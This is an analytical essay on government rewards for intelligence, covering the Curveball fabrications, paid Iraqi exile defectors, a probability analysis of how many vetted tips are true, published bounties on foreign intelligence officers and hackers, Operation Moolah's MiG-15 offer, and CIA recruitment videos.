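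Applicants qualified through their expertise and did not have to reveal secrets. Many could also leave home legally, so they ran much less risk than a spy. A bill introduced in 2002 would have offered visas to Iraqi weapons scientists and their families in exchange for information about Iraq's programs, but Congress never enacted it. The rocket engineer could not have used either measure. She would need the CIA to take an interest in her and find room for her family among the 100 places.

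## When paid information is false

The money and visas that attract real insiders also attract people who know nothing. The hidden rocket plant illustrates three ways a reward can corrupt information.

Some informants make up information for the money. For example, a truck driver might send in the coordinates of a quarry and describe a factory inside the hill there, though he has never been inside it.

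Sources may also exaggerate to please the buyer. The engineer knows about casting equipment, but analysts keep asking her about nuclear warheads, so she notices what they want and begins to recall hints from her managers. A public offer makes this easier because sources can see what the payer hopes to learn before anyone questions them.

The target state can also plant false information. Its security service answers the advertisement and describes a facility that doesn't exist, so that the state offering the reward makes a false accusation or distrusts the next genuine tip. The service also learns from any follow-up questions what that state doesn't know.

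### Curveball

The best-documented case of an informant inventing information is that of Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans code-named Curveball. He wasn't answering a published reward offer. He flew to Munich in November 1999, applied for asylum, and said he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, he changed his story after officials sent him to a refugee center full of other Iraqis seeking visas. He then told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological weapons.

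Germany granted him asylum in 2001. The BND gave him a furnished apartment, language lessons and a stipend he could live on without working. He increasingly asked for money, and once he had asylum, he largely stopped cooperating. A CIA officer later noted that he had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement, and suspected that he had been embellishing.

The BND questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001, usually in Arabic through an interpreter. It passed summaries in German to a team in Munich from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The team translated them into English, summarized them again, and sent them to Washington. About 95 reports reached the CIA's center for weapons analysis, where artists turned his crude sketches into detailed drawings.

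Germany's BND would not let the Americans question Curveball, its Iraqi informant, saying he hated them and spoke no English. The DIA saw its role as only passing on his reports and left the CIA's analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge whether the truck-mounted weapons labs he described were technically plausible, but nobody established whether he had held the job he claimed.

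There were many warnings. In May 2000 the BND let an American doctor, whom it introduced as a German, take a blood sample from Curveball that might show exposure to biological agents. The test was inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. Satellite photographs from 1997 showed a wall where he said trucks had driven in and out of a warehouse. CIA analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites.

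Tyler Drumheller, who ran CIA operations in Europe, said that a BND representative told him over lunch in the fall of 2002 that Curveball was "crazy" and probably a fabricator. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that the representative later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that nobody could verify the information. When the chief analyst on the case said at a CIA meeting that she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet, the officer responsible for Germany replied that Curveball had found them there too.

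None of this changed the official assessment. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports, while three other people had supplied one each. President Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

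On 5 February Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness had described the trucks and an accident that killed 12 technicians. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had only heard rumors of an accident, but American investigators recorded that he claimed to have been there. The BND had an obvious interest in blaming Washington. The repeated translation may also explain the difference, but the BND had refused to give the CIA its transcripts. George Tenet, the CIA's director, and his deputy both denied knowing before the speech that Curveball might be a fabricator. Prados finds their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

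Three days after the speech, UN inspectors searched the warehouse. They found no trace of biological agents, and a solid six-foot wall blocked the truck route he had described. On 7 March the chief inspector reported "no evidence" of mobile production facilities in Iraq. The invasion began about two weeks later.

American investigators then found Curveball's personnel file in Baghdad. He had finished last in his engineering class, and his employer had fired him in 1995, just when he claimed to have started work on the trucks. Travel records showed he was outside Iraq during the supposed accident in 1998. The Germans finally let a CIA officer question him in March 2004, and the agency withdrew all his reports that May.

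A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that heavy reliance on Curveball was the main reason American intelligence had misjudged Iraq's biological program. His effect on the decision to invade is less clear. Shortly before Powell's speech, a CIA supervisor wrote to the doctor that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, though the supervisor later told Senate investigators that this was only his opinion.

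### The Information Collection Program

The United States also paid an organization to find Iraqi informants. The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile coalition led by Ahmad Chalabi, wanted Washington to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The State Department gave the INC's foundation nearly $33 million between March 2000 and September 2003, according to GAO's *State Department* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors. The money paid for a television station, a newspaper, and the Information Collection Program, which gathered information on Iraq's government and its suspected weapons. The INC also introduced defectors to American intelligence.

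The State Department's inspector general questioned about $2.2 million of the foundation's early costs. He found serious weaknesses in how the collection program handled cash, but no evidence of fraud. Department officials also doubted the value of the information, and in May 2002 they decided to stop funding the program.

The Pentagon took over the defector program. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the United States Government's Relationship with the Iraqi National Congress* reports that the deputy national security adviser did not want to lose one of the few sources on Iraq when war was possible. During the transfer, the State Department told congressional staff that the program had produced valuable results, which is hard to reconcile with its doubts. The Pentagon paid the INC $340,000 a month until May 2004. VOA's *US Halts $340,000 Monthly Payment to Chalabi's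 Iraqi National Congress* (2004) reported that officials attributed the end of the payments to the coming transfer of power in Iraq, not to the quality of the information.

By then the DIA had reviewed the information from the INC's defectors and concluded that most of it had little or no value, and that several of the defectors had invented or exaggerated their credentials, according to OODA Loop (2003).

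One of these defectors said that Iraq had decided to build mobile biological laboratories, which seemed to confirm Curveball's story. The DIA warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report. Analysts started using the report again two months later, and it contributed to the October assessment and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended the meetings to prepare the speech, but didn't realize that this defector was the source.

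The Senate's intelligence committee investigated the INC and published its findings in September 2006. In *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report*, Rockefeller (2006), the committee's senior Democrat, told the Senate that the group had used defectors to pass on false information to influence American policy. *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief* reported that five Republicans on the committee replied that the INC's information had "played little role" in judgments about Iraq's weapons. The Silberman-Robb commission also thought the INC's overall effect was small. But the defector who seemed to confirm Curveball's story probably mattered more than a single report would suggest.

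Some officials suspected that the INC had coached Curveball, because his brother had worked as a bodyguard for Chalabi. *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) quotes the Senate committee as calling the family connection "coincidental", and the commission found no link either.

Foreign governments could also have used the INC to plant information. According to Rockefeller, American intelligence agencies had repeatedly warned that hostile services had penetrated the group. The concern was reasonable, since the INC's foundation had offices in Tehran and Damascus. But no public evidence shows that a foreign government planted any particular report.

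### How many believed tips are true

Even a good check can leave a payer believing mostly false tips. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows why. It gives the chance that a tip is true once it has passed a check:

*P(true | passes) = P(passes | true) × P(true) / P(passes)*

The vertical bar means "given that". The answer depends both on how often the check is right and on how many of the tips were true.

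Suppose a program receives 1,000 tips about undeclared missile plants, and 10 are true. Analysts compare each tip with satellite images, a check that passes 90 percent of true tips and 5 percent of false ones. On average, 9 true tips and 49.5 of the 990 false ones pass, so only about 15 percent of the tips that pass are true. An official who knows that the check rejects 95 percent of false tips might wrongly assume that a tip that passes is 95 percent likely to be true.

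A second check that is equally good and fully independent raises the share to 77 percent. The checks are independent if a false tip that has passed one is no more likely than any other false tip to pass the next. That is hard to achieve, because a liar who studied satellite images before choosing his hill will probably pass two checks that both rely on satellite images.

| Situation | True tips that pass | False tips that pass | Share that are true |
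|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| One check | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Two independent checks | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Two overlapping checks: half the false tips that pass the first also pass the second | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |
| One weak check that passes 60 percent of false tips | 9 | 594 | 1.5% |
| One check, after a larger reward brings 2,000 tips, 12 of them true | 10.8 | 99.4 | 10% |

The CIA's analysts used something like the weak check on Curveball. A chemical engineer with internet access can describe a plausible germ factory whether or not one exists, so technical plausibility is little evidence that he is telling the truth. Officials were also told that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design. But *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg's finding that apparently nobody had produced anything except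 drawings. Even a working copy would have shown only that such trucks were possible.

The last row shows a drawback of raising the reward. The program gains about two more true tips that pass, but it must also handle twice as many false ones. A larger reward is therefore more useful to a program that can run a second check.

A former DIA official who helped question about 50 Iraqi emigrants in Germany before the war told the Los Angeles Times that most of what they said was "garbage".

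### Safeguards and their limits

Paying only after physical confirmation is the most direct protection against fabricated claims. The truck driver would get nothing for his quarry, and Curveball would have received no stipend if the BND had first required a search of the warehouse. But the confirmation has to test the claim itself. Analysts had confirmed that some of the buildings Curveball described existed, which showed only that he knew where they were.

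This safeguard also makes the offer less attractive to honest informants. The engineer would have to wait longer for a payment she might never receive, which lowers her expected gain from informing.

Physical confirmation fails when the target state controls access to the site. If the engineer's government keeps inspectors out of the hill, nobody can confirm her tip or disprove the driver's. If it delays them for a month, it can remove the casting equipment and make her look like a liar. It can also support a planted tip by digging a tunnel entrance and parking trucks outside for satellites to photograph.

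The payer may also refuse to accept a negative result. UN inspectors had spent years searching Iraq for mobile laboratories, and a CIA memorandum treated their failure to find any as a sign that the laboratories were well hidden. By that reasoning, no search could have cleared Iraq, even though it had let inspectors in.

Independent sources can still help when a site is closed, if the target doesn't control them. A foreign supplier's invoice for casting equipment would support the engineer's story without anyone entering the hill. But intelligence services hide their sources from one another, so two services can rely on the same liar and think they have two separate sources. British intelligence was also receiving Curveball's reports, so its partial support for him was not independent. BND officials said American colleagues repeatedly assured them that three or four other sources supported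 him. Sources are independent only if they learned the information separately, and services may have to reveal more about them to establish this.

Staged payments give the informant a reason to keep cooperating. The payer might offer a small sum for the plant's location, then more for production figures once later evidence supports them. Germany lost much of this leverage after granting Curveball asylum. However, an informant who is paid for each new report has a reason to keep producing them, even after running out of real information. A security service can also exploit staged payments by giving accurate but harmless details in the early stages, then lying once it has gained the payer's trust.

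Penalties work best on people the payer's courts can reach. The perjury penalty in the proposed chips bill could deter a liar in California but probably not an anonymous one in a closed state. Severe penalties could also frighten off honest people who aren't certain of what they saw, and give liars another reason not to confess. Curveball suggested that a photograph was doctored when the CIA officer showed him the evidence against him, and he eventually stopped talking. In 2005 the BND threatened to take away his salary, housing and protection, but only if he spoke to the Los Angeles Times.

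Some useful checks take little effort and need no access to the target state. In October 2002 the American embassy in Rome received documents that supposedly recorded a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One mentioned a meeting on Wednesday, 7 July 2000, but that date was a Friday. The IAEA recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them, but American agencies had held copies for months without properly checking them. Keeping track of known fabricators also takes little effort. After the failure with the INC's defector, the DIA began attaching its warnings to the original reports so that analysts would not have to remember them.

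### Sources who lie without being paid

Supporters of rewards can reply that unpaid sources lie too. In 2011 Curveball said he had invented his story "to topple the regime", according to Fox News' *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD to topple Saddam Hussein*. The CIA had concluded that he wanted a German visa. The CIA's explanation better fits when he started and stopped talking, and his own account makes him look more admirable, but he may have had both motives.

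The reply is stronger for the INC, whose leaders wanted the United States to remove Saddam Hussein and so had a reason to promote false stories even if Washington had paid them nothing. Unpaid political exiles may be harder to guard against than people who want money, because a government can't deter them from lying by withholding a reward. Officials may also trust them more because they don't ask for money.

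Money creates a separate problem, because a published reward of $20 million draws tips from thousands of people who have no political cause and know nothing about the subject. But well-paid sources, such as Tolkachev, can be accurate.

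## Bounties that name foreign intelligence and military officers

A named bounty seeks a particular foreign officer. A tip about where that officer will be on a given day is easier to check than a tip about a hidden factory, because police can sometimes go and look. A drawback is that the officer can also read the offer.

A government may publish a bounty naming a foreign officer to get him arrested, which usually means waiting for him to visit a country that will cooperate. It may instead want information about his operations, which a colleague could supply without knowing where he is. Or it may mainly want to blame him publicly for an attack, discourage him from traveling, or make his colleagues wonder who informed on him.

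These aims can conflict. In 2018 Xu Yanjun, an officer in China's Ministry of State Security, traveled to Belgium to meet an engineer from an American company, who he thought would bring him aviation secrets. American prosecutors had kept the charges against him secret. Belgian police arrested him, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He probably would not have made the trip if the United States had published a bounty naming him.

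### Russian and North Korean officers

In April 2022 Rewards for Justice offered up to $10 million for information on six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The U.S. Department of State (2022) accused them of involvement in NotPetya, malware that damaged computers around the world in June 2017. It hit hospitals in western Pennsylvania, a large drug company and other American firms, and cost them nearly $1 billion. SC Magazine reported that all six belonged to Unit 74455, the hacking group known as Sandworm, and that the United States had indicted them in 2020 but had not extradited them.

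The program made a similar offer in September 2024 for information on five officers of another GRU unit, 29155, and a Russian civilian, Amin Stigal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Russian GRU Officers and One Civilian Charged* alleges that they attacked Ukrainian government computers in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion. Their WhisperGate software looked like ransomware but destroyed data. The targets included the education and agriculture ministries. The hackers also allegedly stole patients' health records and offered stolen data for sale.

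This offer sought the men's locations and information about the GRU's hacking and the people and organizations associated with it. The Record's *US posts indictments, rewards in Russia’s WhisperGate hacks against Ukraine* cites an FBI assessment that the unit's hackers are junior officers who rely partly on known cybercriminals. A criminal who sold them a hacking tool may be more likely to inform on them than another lieutenant, since he has less reason to be loyal and may find it easier to leave Russia.

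In September 2025 the State Department advertised up to $10 million for information on three officers of Center 16, a unit of Russia's FSB security service. SecurityWeek reports that the department accused Pavel Akulov, Mikhail Gavrilov and Marat Tyukov of conspiring to hack energy companies so that Russia could disrupt and damage their facilities. The alleged targets included nuclear power plants and more than 380 foreign energy companies in 135 countries.

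The offer most closely connected to weapons information concerns Rim Jong Hyok, whom the United States accuses of hacking for North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, a military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged for Involvement in Ransomware Attacks*, he and his associates extorted American hospitals and used the ransoms to rent servers for attacks on defense organizations. Their victims included defense contractors and two U.S. Air Force bases. The group stole old technical information about military aircraft and limited information about uranium processing.

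In July 2024, the program offered up to $10 million for information that identifies or locates Rim. The most reachable informants are probably the people in Hong Kong who allegedly helped launder the ransoms. In at least one case, they converted cryptocurrency into Chinese yuan, which someone withdrew from a cash machine near a bridge to North Korea. The launderers may not know where Rim lives, but they might be able to identify another hacker, and the program's standing offer on state-sponsored hacking would also reward that information.

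Naming someone also reduces what an informant can sell. The hacking provision in the program's statute rewards identifying or locating a person, so once an offer names an officer, mostly his location is left to report. If he works at a known headquarters in Moscow, his location is worth little until he travels. An offer made in June 2026 avoids this problem. The Record's *US posts $10 million reward over Russian cyber campaign targeting Signal, WhatsApp* reports that the offer sought the members of two hacking groups linked to Russian security agencies but named only the groups.

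### Iranian officers in wartime

The rewards offered in 2026 for information on Iran's leaders differed because the United States was at war with their government and could use a leader's location for an air strike as well as an arrest.

*US offers reward for information on Iran's supreme leader, senior officials* (Jones, 2026) reports that on 13 March the program offered up to $10 million for information on senior Iranian military and intelligence officials. The ten people covered included Ali Larijani, a senior security official, and Esmail Khatib, the intelligence minister, both of whom were dead within five days. *Iran confirms the death of its intelligence chief* (NPR, 2026) reports that Iran confirmed Khatib's death after Israel said it had killed him in an overnight strike, a day after Larijani's.

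No public evidence connects either death to a tip. The Daily Wire's *He Threatened America — Then Came The Strike His Words Now Haunt* quotes Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, on Larijani's bounty: "We did it for free." The boast fits the timing, since four days would be very little time to receive a stranger's tip, check it and plan a strike. Even so, an Iranian bodyguard who read the next offer could reasonably assume that a tip might get the person he was guarding killed, and perhaps people nearby. NPR reports that the March strikes also killed some of the officials' relatives.

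The program published a new list in August. The Jerusalem Post's *US targets Iranian IRGC leaders with Rewards for Justice program* describes rewards for information on five Revolutionary Guards commanders and nine other officials, again including the supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. Five of those nine officials were listed only by post, such as secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. Listing a post is practical because the entry still applies if the person holding it is killed, as has happened repeatedly in the war. The five commanders included the intelligence chief Majid Khademi, although an Israeli strike had killed him in April and the Guards had confirmed his death at the time.

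Ynet's *US puts $10 million bounty on Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026) quotes the program as also asking for information on "other key IRGC leaders" and on the Guards' branches. An informant could therefore qualify without knowing anything about the people listed.

Ten days later the program offered $10 million for the whereabouts of Amir Yaryab, whom it described as the leader of the Guards' cyber command (Greig, 2026, *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*). The August list had named Hamidreza Lashgarian as the leader. The leader may have changed, or one of the offers may have been wrong. Along with the dead commander, this discrepancy suggests that the program did not check its August list very carefully before publishing it.

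Iran has long treated such offers as attempts to recruit spies. When the United States offered up to $15 million in 2019 for information on the Guards' finances, an Iranian spokesperson called the offer a reward for "treason and espionage", according to Crisis Group.

### China's offers

In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin offered a reward for information on three alleged employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The wanted notice listed Robert J. Snelling, Stephen W. Johnson and Katheryn A. Wilson as staff of the agency's Office of Tailored Access Operations, according to *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks* (Yuan, 2025). The police accused them of attacking computer systems used for the Asian Winter Games, which Harbin had hosted that February. The police do not appear to have published the size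 of the reward.

The Chinese authorities gave more detail about the cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games than about the suspects. They blamed the United States for two-thirds of the attacks they detected during the Games, according to Bangkok Post's *China accuses US spies of Asian Winter Games cyberattacks*, but a count by country can't show which person was responsible. Cui (2025), in *Police hunt three NSA agents over cyberattacks*, reports that investigators thought artificial intelligence had probably assisted the attackers. Fortune (2025) noted that the police did not explain how they had obtained the three suspects' names or where they thought the suspects were. The police also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement, according to Chen, Master and Lee in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.

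The NSA does not appear to have confirmed or denied employing the three. If it doesn't employ them, the offer does the agency no harm but could still cause trouble for a traveler named Robert Snelling.

In June 2025, police in the Chinese city of Guangzhou offered 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) each for 20 people they accused of hacking for the Taiwanese military's cyber command. In October, police in Xiamen, also in China, offered up to 10,000 yuan for 18 alleged members of a Taiwanese psychological warfare unit and published their photographs and identity card numbers. Taiwan's defense ministry rejected the October accusations and called them an attempt to divide Taiwan's people.

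An offer of $1,400 is unlikely to persuade anyone to betray a Taiwanese officer. Even if nobody responds, publishing a police notice supports China's claim that Taiwan is its territory, because the notice treats the officers as ordinary suspects under Chinese law.

| Announced | People sought | Maximum reward | Published support for the accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Six GRU officers | $10 million | Indictment |
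| July 2024 | Rim Jong Hyok | $10 million | Indictment and technical reports from governments and companies |
| September 2024 | Five GRU officers and Amin Stigal | $10 million | Indictment and a technical advisory backed by nine governments |
| April 2025 | Three alleged NSA employees | None published | Police notice and findings by Chinese technical teams |
| June 2025 | 20 alleged Taiwanese military hackers | About $1,400 each | Police notice and a Chinese technical report |
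| September 2025 | Three FSB officers | $10 million | Indictment |
| October 2025 | 18 alleged Taiwanese psychological warfare officers | About $1,400 each | Police notice |
| August 2026 | Iranian commanders and officials | $10 million | State Department statement |
| September 2026 | Amir Yaryab | $10 million | State Department statement |

The American accusations against the Russian and North Korean hackers have better published support than China's accusations do. An indictment gives dates, methods and victims, and a grand jury has to approve it, although the jurors hear only the prosecution's side. Outside agencies and companies also published technical details of the WhisperGate and North Korean attacks, which other specialists could check. The reward offers for information on Iran's leaders relied mainly on the American designation of the Guards as a terrorist organization, and gave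 much less detail about what each person had done.

However, these accusations are unlikely to be properly tested in court. If the defendants stay in their home countries, prosecutors will not have to prove the evidence at a trial where the defendants could challenge it.

### What a bounty achieves when its subject stays home

None of the people in the table seems to have appeared in court in the country that offered the reward. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens, and North Korea will not hand over a hacker who works for it.

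Supporters of named bounties can argue that the bounties should not be judged by arrests alone. A wanted officer has to avoid countries that might hand him over, and may never be able to take a job abroad or use a foreign bank. A talented young programmer who sees this might refuse to join the officer's unit, or might join but sell information to protect his own future. This argument is most plausible for people like the four lieutenants in the WhisperGate case, who have most of their careers ahead of them.

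Much of the pressure on a named officer comes from the indictment, because he would risk arrest abroad even without a reward. The reward adds a reason for a hotel clerk in Dubai or a former girlfriend to report him. It may matter little for many Russian officers, because Russia has restricted foreign travel by its security personnel since 2014, partly to keep them out of countries that might extradite them to the United States.

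The clearest account of personal pressure concerns the civilian, Stigal. Red Hot Cyber reports that Stigal, who was expelled from a technical college in his first year for absenteeism, lives under constant stress and says he is innocent. The alleged attacks began before he was 20. Such pressure may be hardest on hired helpers because they don't have a military career and a general to protect them.

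There is little sign that the offers have deterred the agencies themselves. In 2025 the United States offered $10 million for information on the hackers behind CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Guards that American officials had accused of attacking water utilities. Greig reports that since late July 2026 American officials have warned of new Iranian attacks on the water industry that breached more than 100 organizations in at least 12 states. The war gave Iran a strong reason to attack, so this case can't show what a bounty would do in peacetime. Even in peacetime, though, an agency can replace an officer who becomes too nervous to continue.

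Repeated publicity has not solved the problem of getting suspects into custody either. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced new and updated charges against 17 people who allegedly hacked universities, companies and government agencies for the Guards and other Iranian clients. The Jerusalem Post's *US Justice Department charges 17 hackers working for IRGC* reports that prosecutors had first charged nine of them in March 2018. More than eight years later, the program was offering $10 million for the location of several of the 17.

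Named bounties succeed at public attribution because it requires no informant. They may also have bought useful information in secret. The program's two acknowledged payments for information on North Korea's finances show that it can do this, but no payment for information on any of these officers is publicly known.

### The argument over imitation

Critics can say that the United States has taught its rivals a method to use against Americans. In March 2025 Rewards for Justice offered up to $10 million for information on ten Chinese nationals accused of hacking, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. Six weeks later, the Harbin police published their offer for information on the alleged NSA employees. It followed much the same pattern, naming the accused and their employer, alleging an attack on infrastructure and offering a reward.

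The timing makes imitation plausible but doesn't prove it, because Chinese authorities could have made the Harbin offer even if Washington had never named a Chinese officer. In July 2023, Hong Kong's police had already offered bounties of HK$1 million each for eight activists living abroad.

American officials can also point out that they publish indictments and would give the accused a public trial. That difference may not help an NSA employee who changes planes in a country friendly to China. The police there would decide whether to detain her, and they might care more about relations with Beijing than about the quality of the evidence.

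If other countries copy these bounties, the practice could eventually harm the United States more than its rivals. Current and former US intelligence staff travel widely, and many list their careers on public websites, while North Korean hackers rarely vacation abroad. This harm is mostly hypothetical so far, since no American is publicly known to have been detained because of a Chinese bounty. There is almost as little evidence that the US bounties help, which weakens the case for naming officers whom prosecutors might otherwise catch by surprise.

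## Reward offers as psychological operations

A reward offer can damage a weapons program even if nobody claims the reward and the rival offering it pays only for advertising. Suppose a rival advertises for information on undeclared missile sites, and the security service guarding a hidden rocket plant sees the advertisement. The service has to assume that the staff have seen it too, and it can't tell who will be tempted. It may read their messages, confiscate their passports, and limit what each of them knows, for example by keeping the engineer who installs casting equipment from meeting the managers who plan production. These precautions take time and money.

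A reward offer meant to cause suspicion is a psychological operation, an attempt to change how an opponent's people behave by influencing what they believe. A bounty on a named person can work the same way. An offer only has to reach an insider's superiors to cause suspicion, whereas to recruit someone it has to reach an insider who believes it.

### Operation Moolah

The best-known offer of this kind dates from the last months of the Korean War. The United States wanted an intact MiG-15, the Soviet-built jet fighter flown by Soviet, Chinese and North Korean pilots. According to *The US Failed to Capture a MiG-15* (2026), American pilots had spent three years working out tactics against a plane none of them had been able to examine.

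Accounts differ on who first thought of buying a MiG-15. In *Operation Moolah*, Friedman reports that Alan Abner, an Air Force captain, said his staff had proposed a secret offer of $10,000, which agents would spread by rumor so that Washington could deny it. Edward Hymoff, a journalist, told Friedman that he had casually suggested a public offer of $100,000 to General Mark Clark, the United Nations commander, on a flight to Tokyo.

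Clark publicly promised $50,000 to any pilot who flew a working combat jet to South Korea, and another $50,000 to the first one to do it. He also guaranteed asylum and said he would keep a pilot's name secret on request. On the night of 26 April 1953, two American bombers dropped more than a million leaflets in Russian, Chinese and Korean along the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. Fourteen radio stations in Japan and South Korea broadcast the offer, and bombers dropped more leaflets over two North Korean airfields in May.

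Clark's chief of psychological warfare told Time magazine that he had "absolutely no expectation of seeing a single MiG". A secret British paper from 1958 described the offer as mainly an attempt to weaken the enemy in the air. According to the paper, Communist commanders would have to screen their pilots, might reject some good ones, and would worry flight leaders by making them watch their own men. Clark also wanted to keep the other side occupied while he settled a dispute with South Korea's president over the armistice talks.

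The results initially appeared impressive. The American propaganda unit that ran the campaign reported that the enemy grounded its MiGs for eight days and then flew 21 percent fewer sorties in May and June than in the 60 days before the offer. According to the British paper, American pilots shot down 13.6 percent of the MiGs they encountered during the campaign, compared with 4.4 percent in the previous 90 days. By the American count, the enemy lost 165 MiGs in those last three months and destroyed three allied aircraft.

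Friedman thinks the Communists had replaced skilled pilots with politically reliable beginners. The American air commander, General Barcus, credited psychological warfare and his pilots equally.

### Other explanations for the flight data

The eight-day grounding may not have happened. American sighting reports recorded about 166 MiGs on 30 April, 30 on 1 May, 44 on 2 May, and none from 3 to 7 May, when the weather was bad. An American general quoted in The National Interest's *Operation Moolah* acknowledged that weather could explain the grounding, but thought commanders had more likely been screening out unreliable pilots.

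American tactics had also changed. Friedman notes that in the last 90 days of the war, American F-86 fighters practically besieged the MiG airfields near the Yalu and shot down many MiGs as they took off or landed. Skilled pilots are nearly as vulnerable as beginners during takeoff and landing, so the new tactics could explain much of the rise in losses even without any screening.

American pilots reported hearing no Russian on the MiGs' radios after 27 April, and the Soviet Union seems to have withdrawn many of its pilots, who were among the most experienced in the war. The offer might have hastened this, because a Soviet defector would have proved that his country was secretly fighting. But Stalin's death in March and the approaching armistice were reason enough to bring pilots home.

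The strongest evidence that the offer alarmed someone is that, soon after the broadcasts began, an unidentified transmitter jammed the Russian version but not the Korean or Chinese ones. Neither bad weather nor a change in American tactics can explain that. The jamming suggests that Soviet commanders took the offer seriously, but not that they grounded pilots because of it.

### No Kum-sok

No pilot accepted the offer before the armistice on 27 July. On 21 September, North Korean lieutenant No Kum-sok landed a MiG-15 at Kimpo Air Base near Seoul. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Story of the MiG-15bis on Display* says he learned of the reward only after landing.

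No told Friedman that he doubted any North Korean pilot had seen the leaflets. The Americans had dropped none at his squadron's base, about 50 miles inside China, and his unit had no radio there. Picking up an enemy leaflet was punishable by death. A pilot who did read one would not have trusted it or known what a dollar could buy, so No thought a promise of freedom and a job in America would have worked better. He also said following the leaflet's flight instructions would have been close to suicidal, because nobody had told the American fighter pilots how to escort a defector.

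This testimony is strong evidence that Moolah failed to recruit anyone. It is weaker evidence that the offer caused no suspicion, because the pilots' commanders could have learned of it from the radio or newspapers even if no pilot had.

No's career also shows that screening might have achieved little. He had been decorated, held a post in his battalion's Communist Party organization, and regularly denounced other officers for lacking enthusiasm. He later recalled rumors in May 1953 that his loyalty was under investigation, but he kept flying. After he defected, North Korea reportedly executed five of his fellow pilots.

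Nobody had set aside money for the reward, according to Kadena Air Base, where the Air Force tested the plane. President Eisenhower disliked the idea of paying a defector and worried that the theft could endanger the armistice. The journalist Blaine Harden, quoted by Friedman, found that the administration secretly tried to avoid paying. More than eight months after the flight, it put the $100,000 in a trust that the pilot, No Kum-sok, couldn't draw on freely. He received $5,000 at once, $250 a month, and money for housing and university fees. He refused to sign for two days because he thought the trust might be a trick.

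Even a government that offers a reward only to cause suspicion takes a risk if it has no plans to pay. As Operation Moolah shows, someone may turn up to claim the money, and other potential informants will see how he is treated. Friedman writes that the CIA wanted the world to know that America paid what it promised, and that paying No let the agency tell other contacts that it did.

### The CIA's public recruitment campaigns

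The CIA now uses social media to reach potential informants in Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Its posts explain how to contact the agency safely, but they advertise no fixed reward. Some include a short film about a fictional official who decides to make contact.

The campaign began with instructions in Russian in 2022. In May 2023 the CIA (2023) opened a Telegram channel with a video for Russians. The agency sought scientists, military officers and diplomats, among others, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kremlin spies watching as CIA tells Russians to get in touch* (2023). In October 2024 the CIA (2024) posted instructions in Mandarin, Korean and Farsi, and said its efforts in Russia had been successful.

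The CIA has since concentrated on China. Two videos in May 2025 portrayed a senior official afraid of being purged and a junior one frustrated with the Communist Party. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that they drew more than 5 million views on their first day. According to StratNews Global, another Mandarin video followed in January 2026 with step-by-step contact instructions. A February video targeted military officers. Later that month, as President Trump considered striking Iran, the agency advised Iranians to use a disposable device and a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet traffic.

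CIA officials say the videos work. One told Cohen that they had led to the recruitment of sources inside China (*CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video*). Another told reporters that more and more people with insights on China were volunteering through the agency's dark web site (CBS News, *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*). But the agency gave CBS no figures, and Newsday (2026) reported the same month that the agency would not say whether earlier videos had produced any sources.

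These claims are weak evidence. The CIA might well have gained sources, but it would have good reason to say so even if it hadn't, because the claim would prompt Chinese security officers to look for traitors. The number of views is weak evidence too. The Washington Times (2026) cited a critic of the Chinese government who put the total above 100 million on YouTube by March 2026, but China blocks YouTube, so many of the viewers were probably elsewhere.

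The target governments have mostly answered with ridicule and warnings:

| Government | When | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | May 2023 | Said its agencies were tracking Western spying |
| Russia | January 2024 | Called such recruitment common and questioned the CIA's choice of social media |
| China | May 2025 | Called the videos a "damning confession" and promised measures against infiltration |
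| China | June 2025 | Called the recruitment effort "farcical" and vowed to expose anyone recruited |
| China | February 2026 | Repeated that it would take all necessary measures |

The Moscow Times (2024) reported the Russian spokesman's 2024 remarks. China's foreign ministry made the May 2025 reply, according to The Standard's *China in response to CIA videos warns of measures against infiltration sabotage*. The Ministry of State Security issued the June statement. Li (2025) reported the ministry's mockery in *State security ministry denounces CIA's recruitment of 'Chinese spies'*, and TRT World's *China slams CIA for violating spycraft with public recruitment efforts* covered its threat to expose spies. Neither Iran nor North Korea appears to have replied publicly to the CIA's posts.

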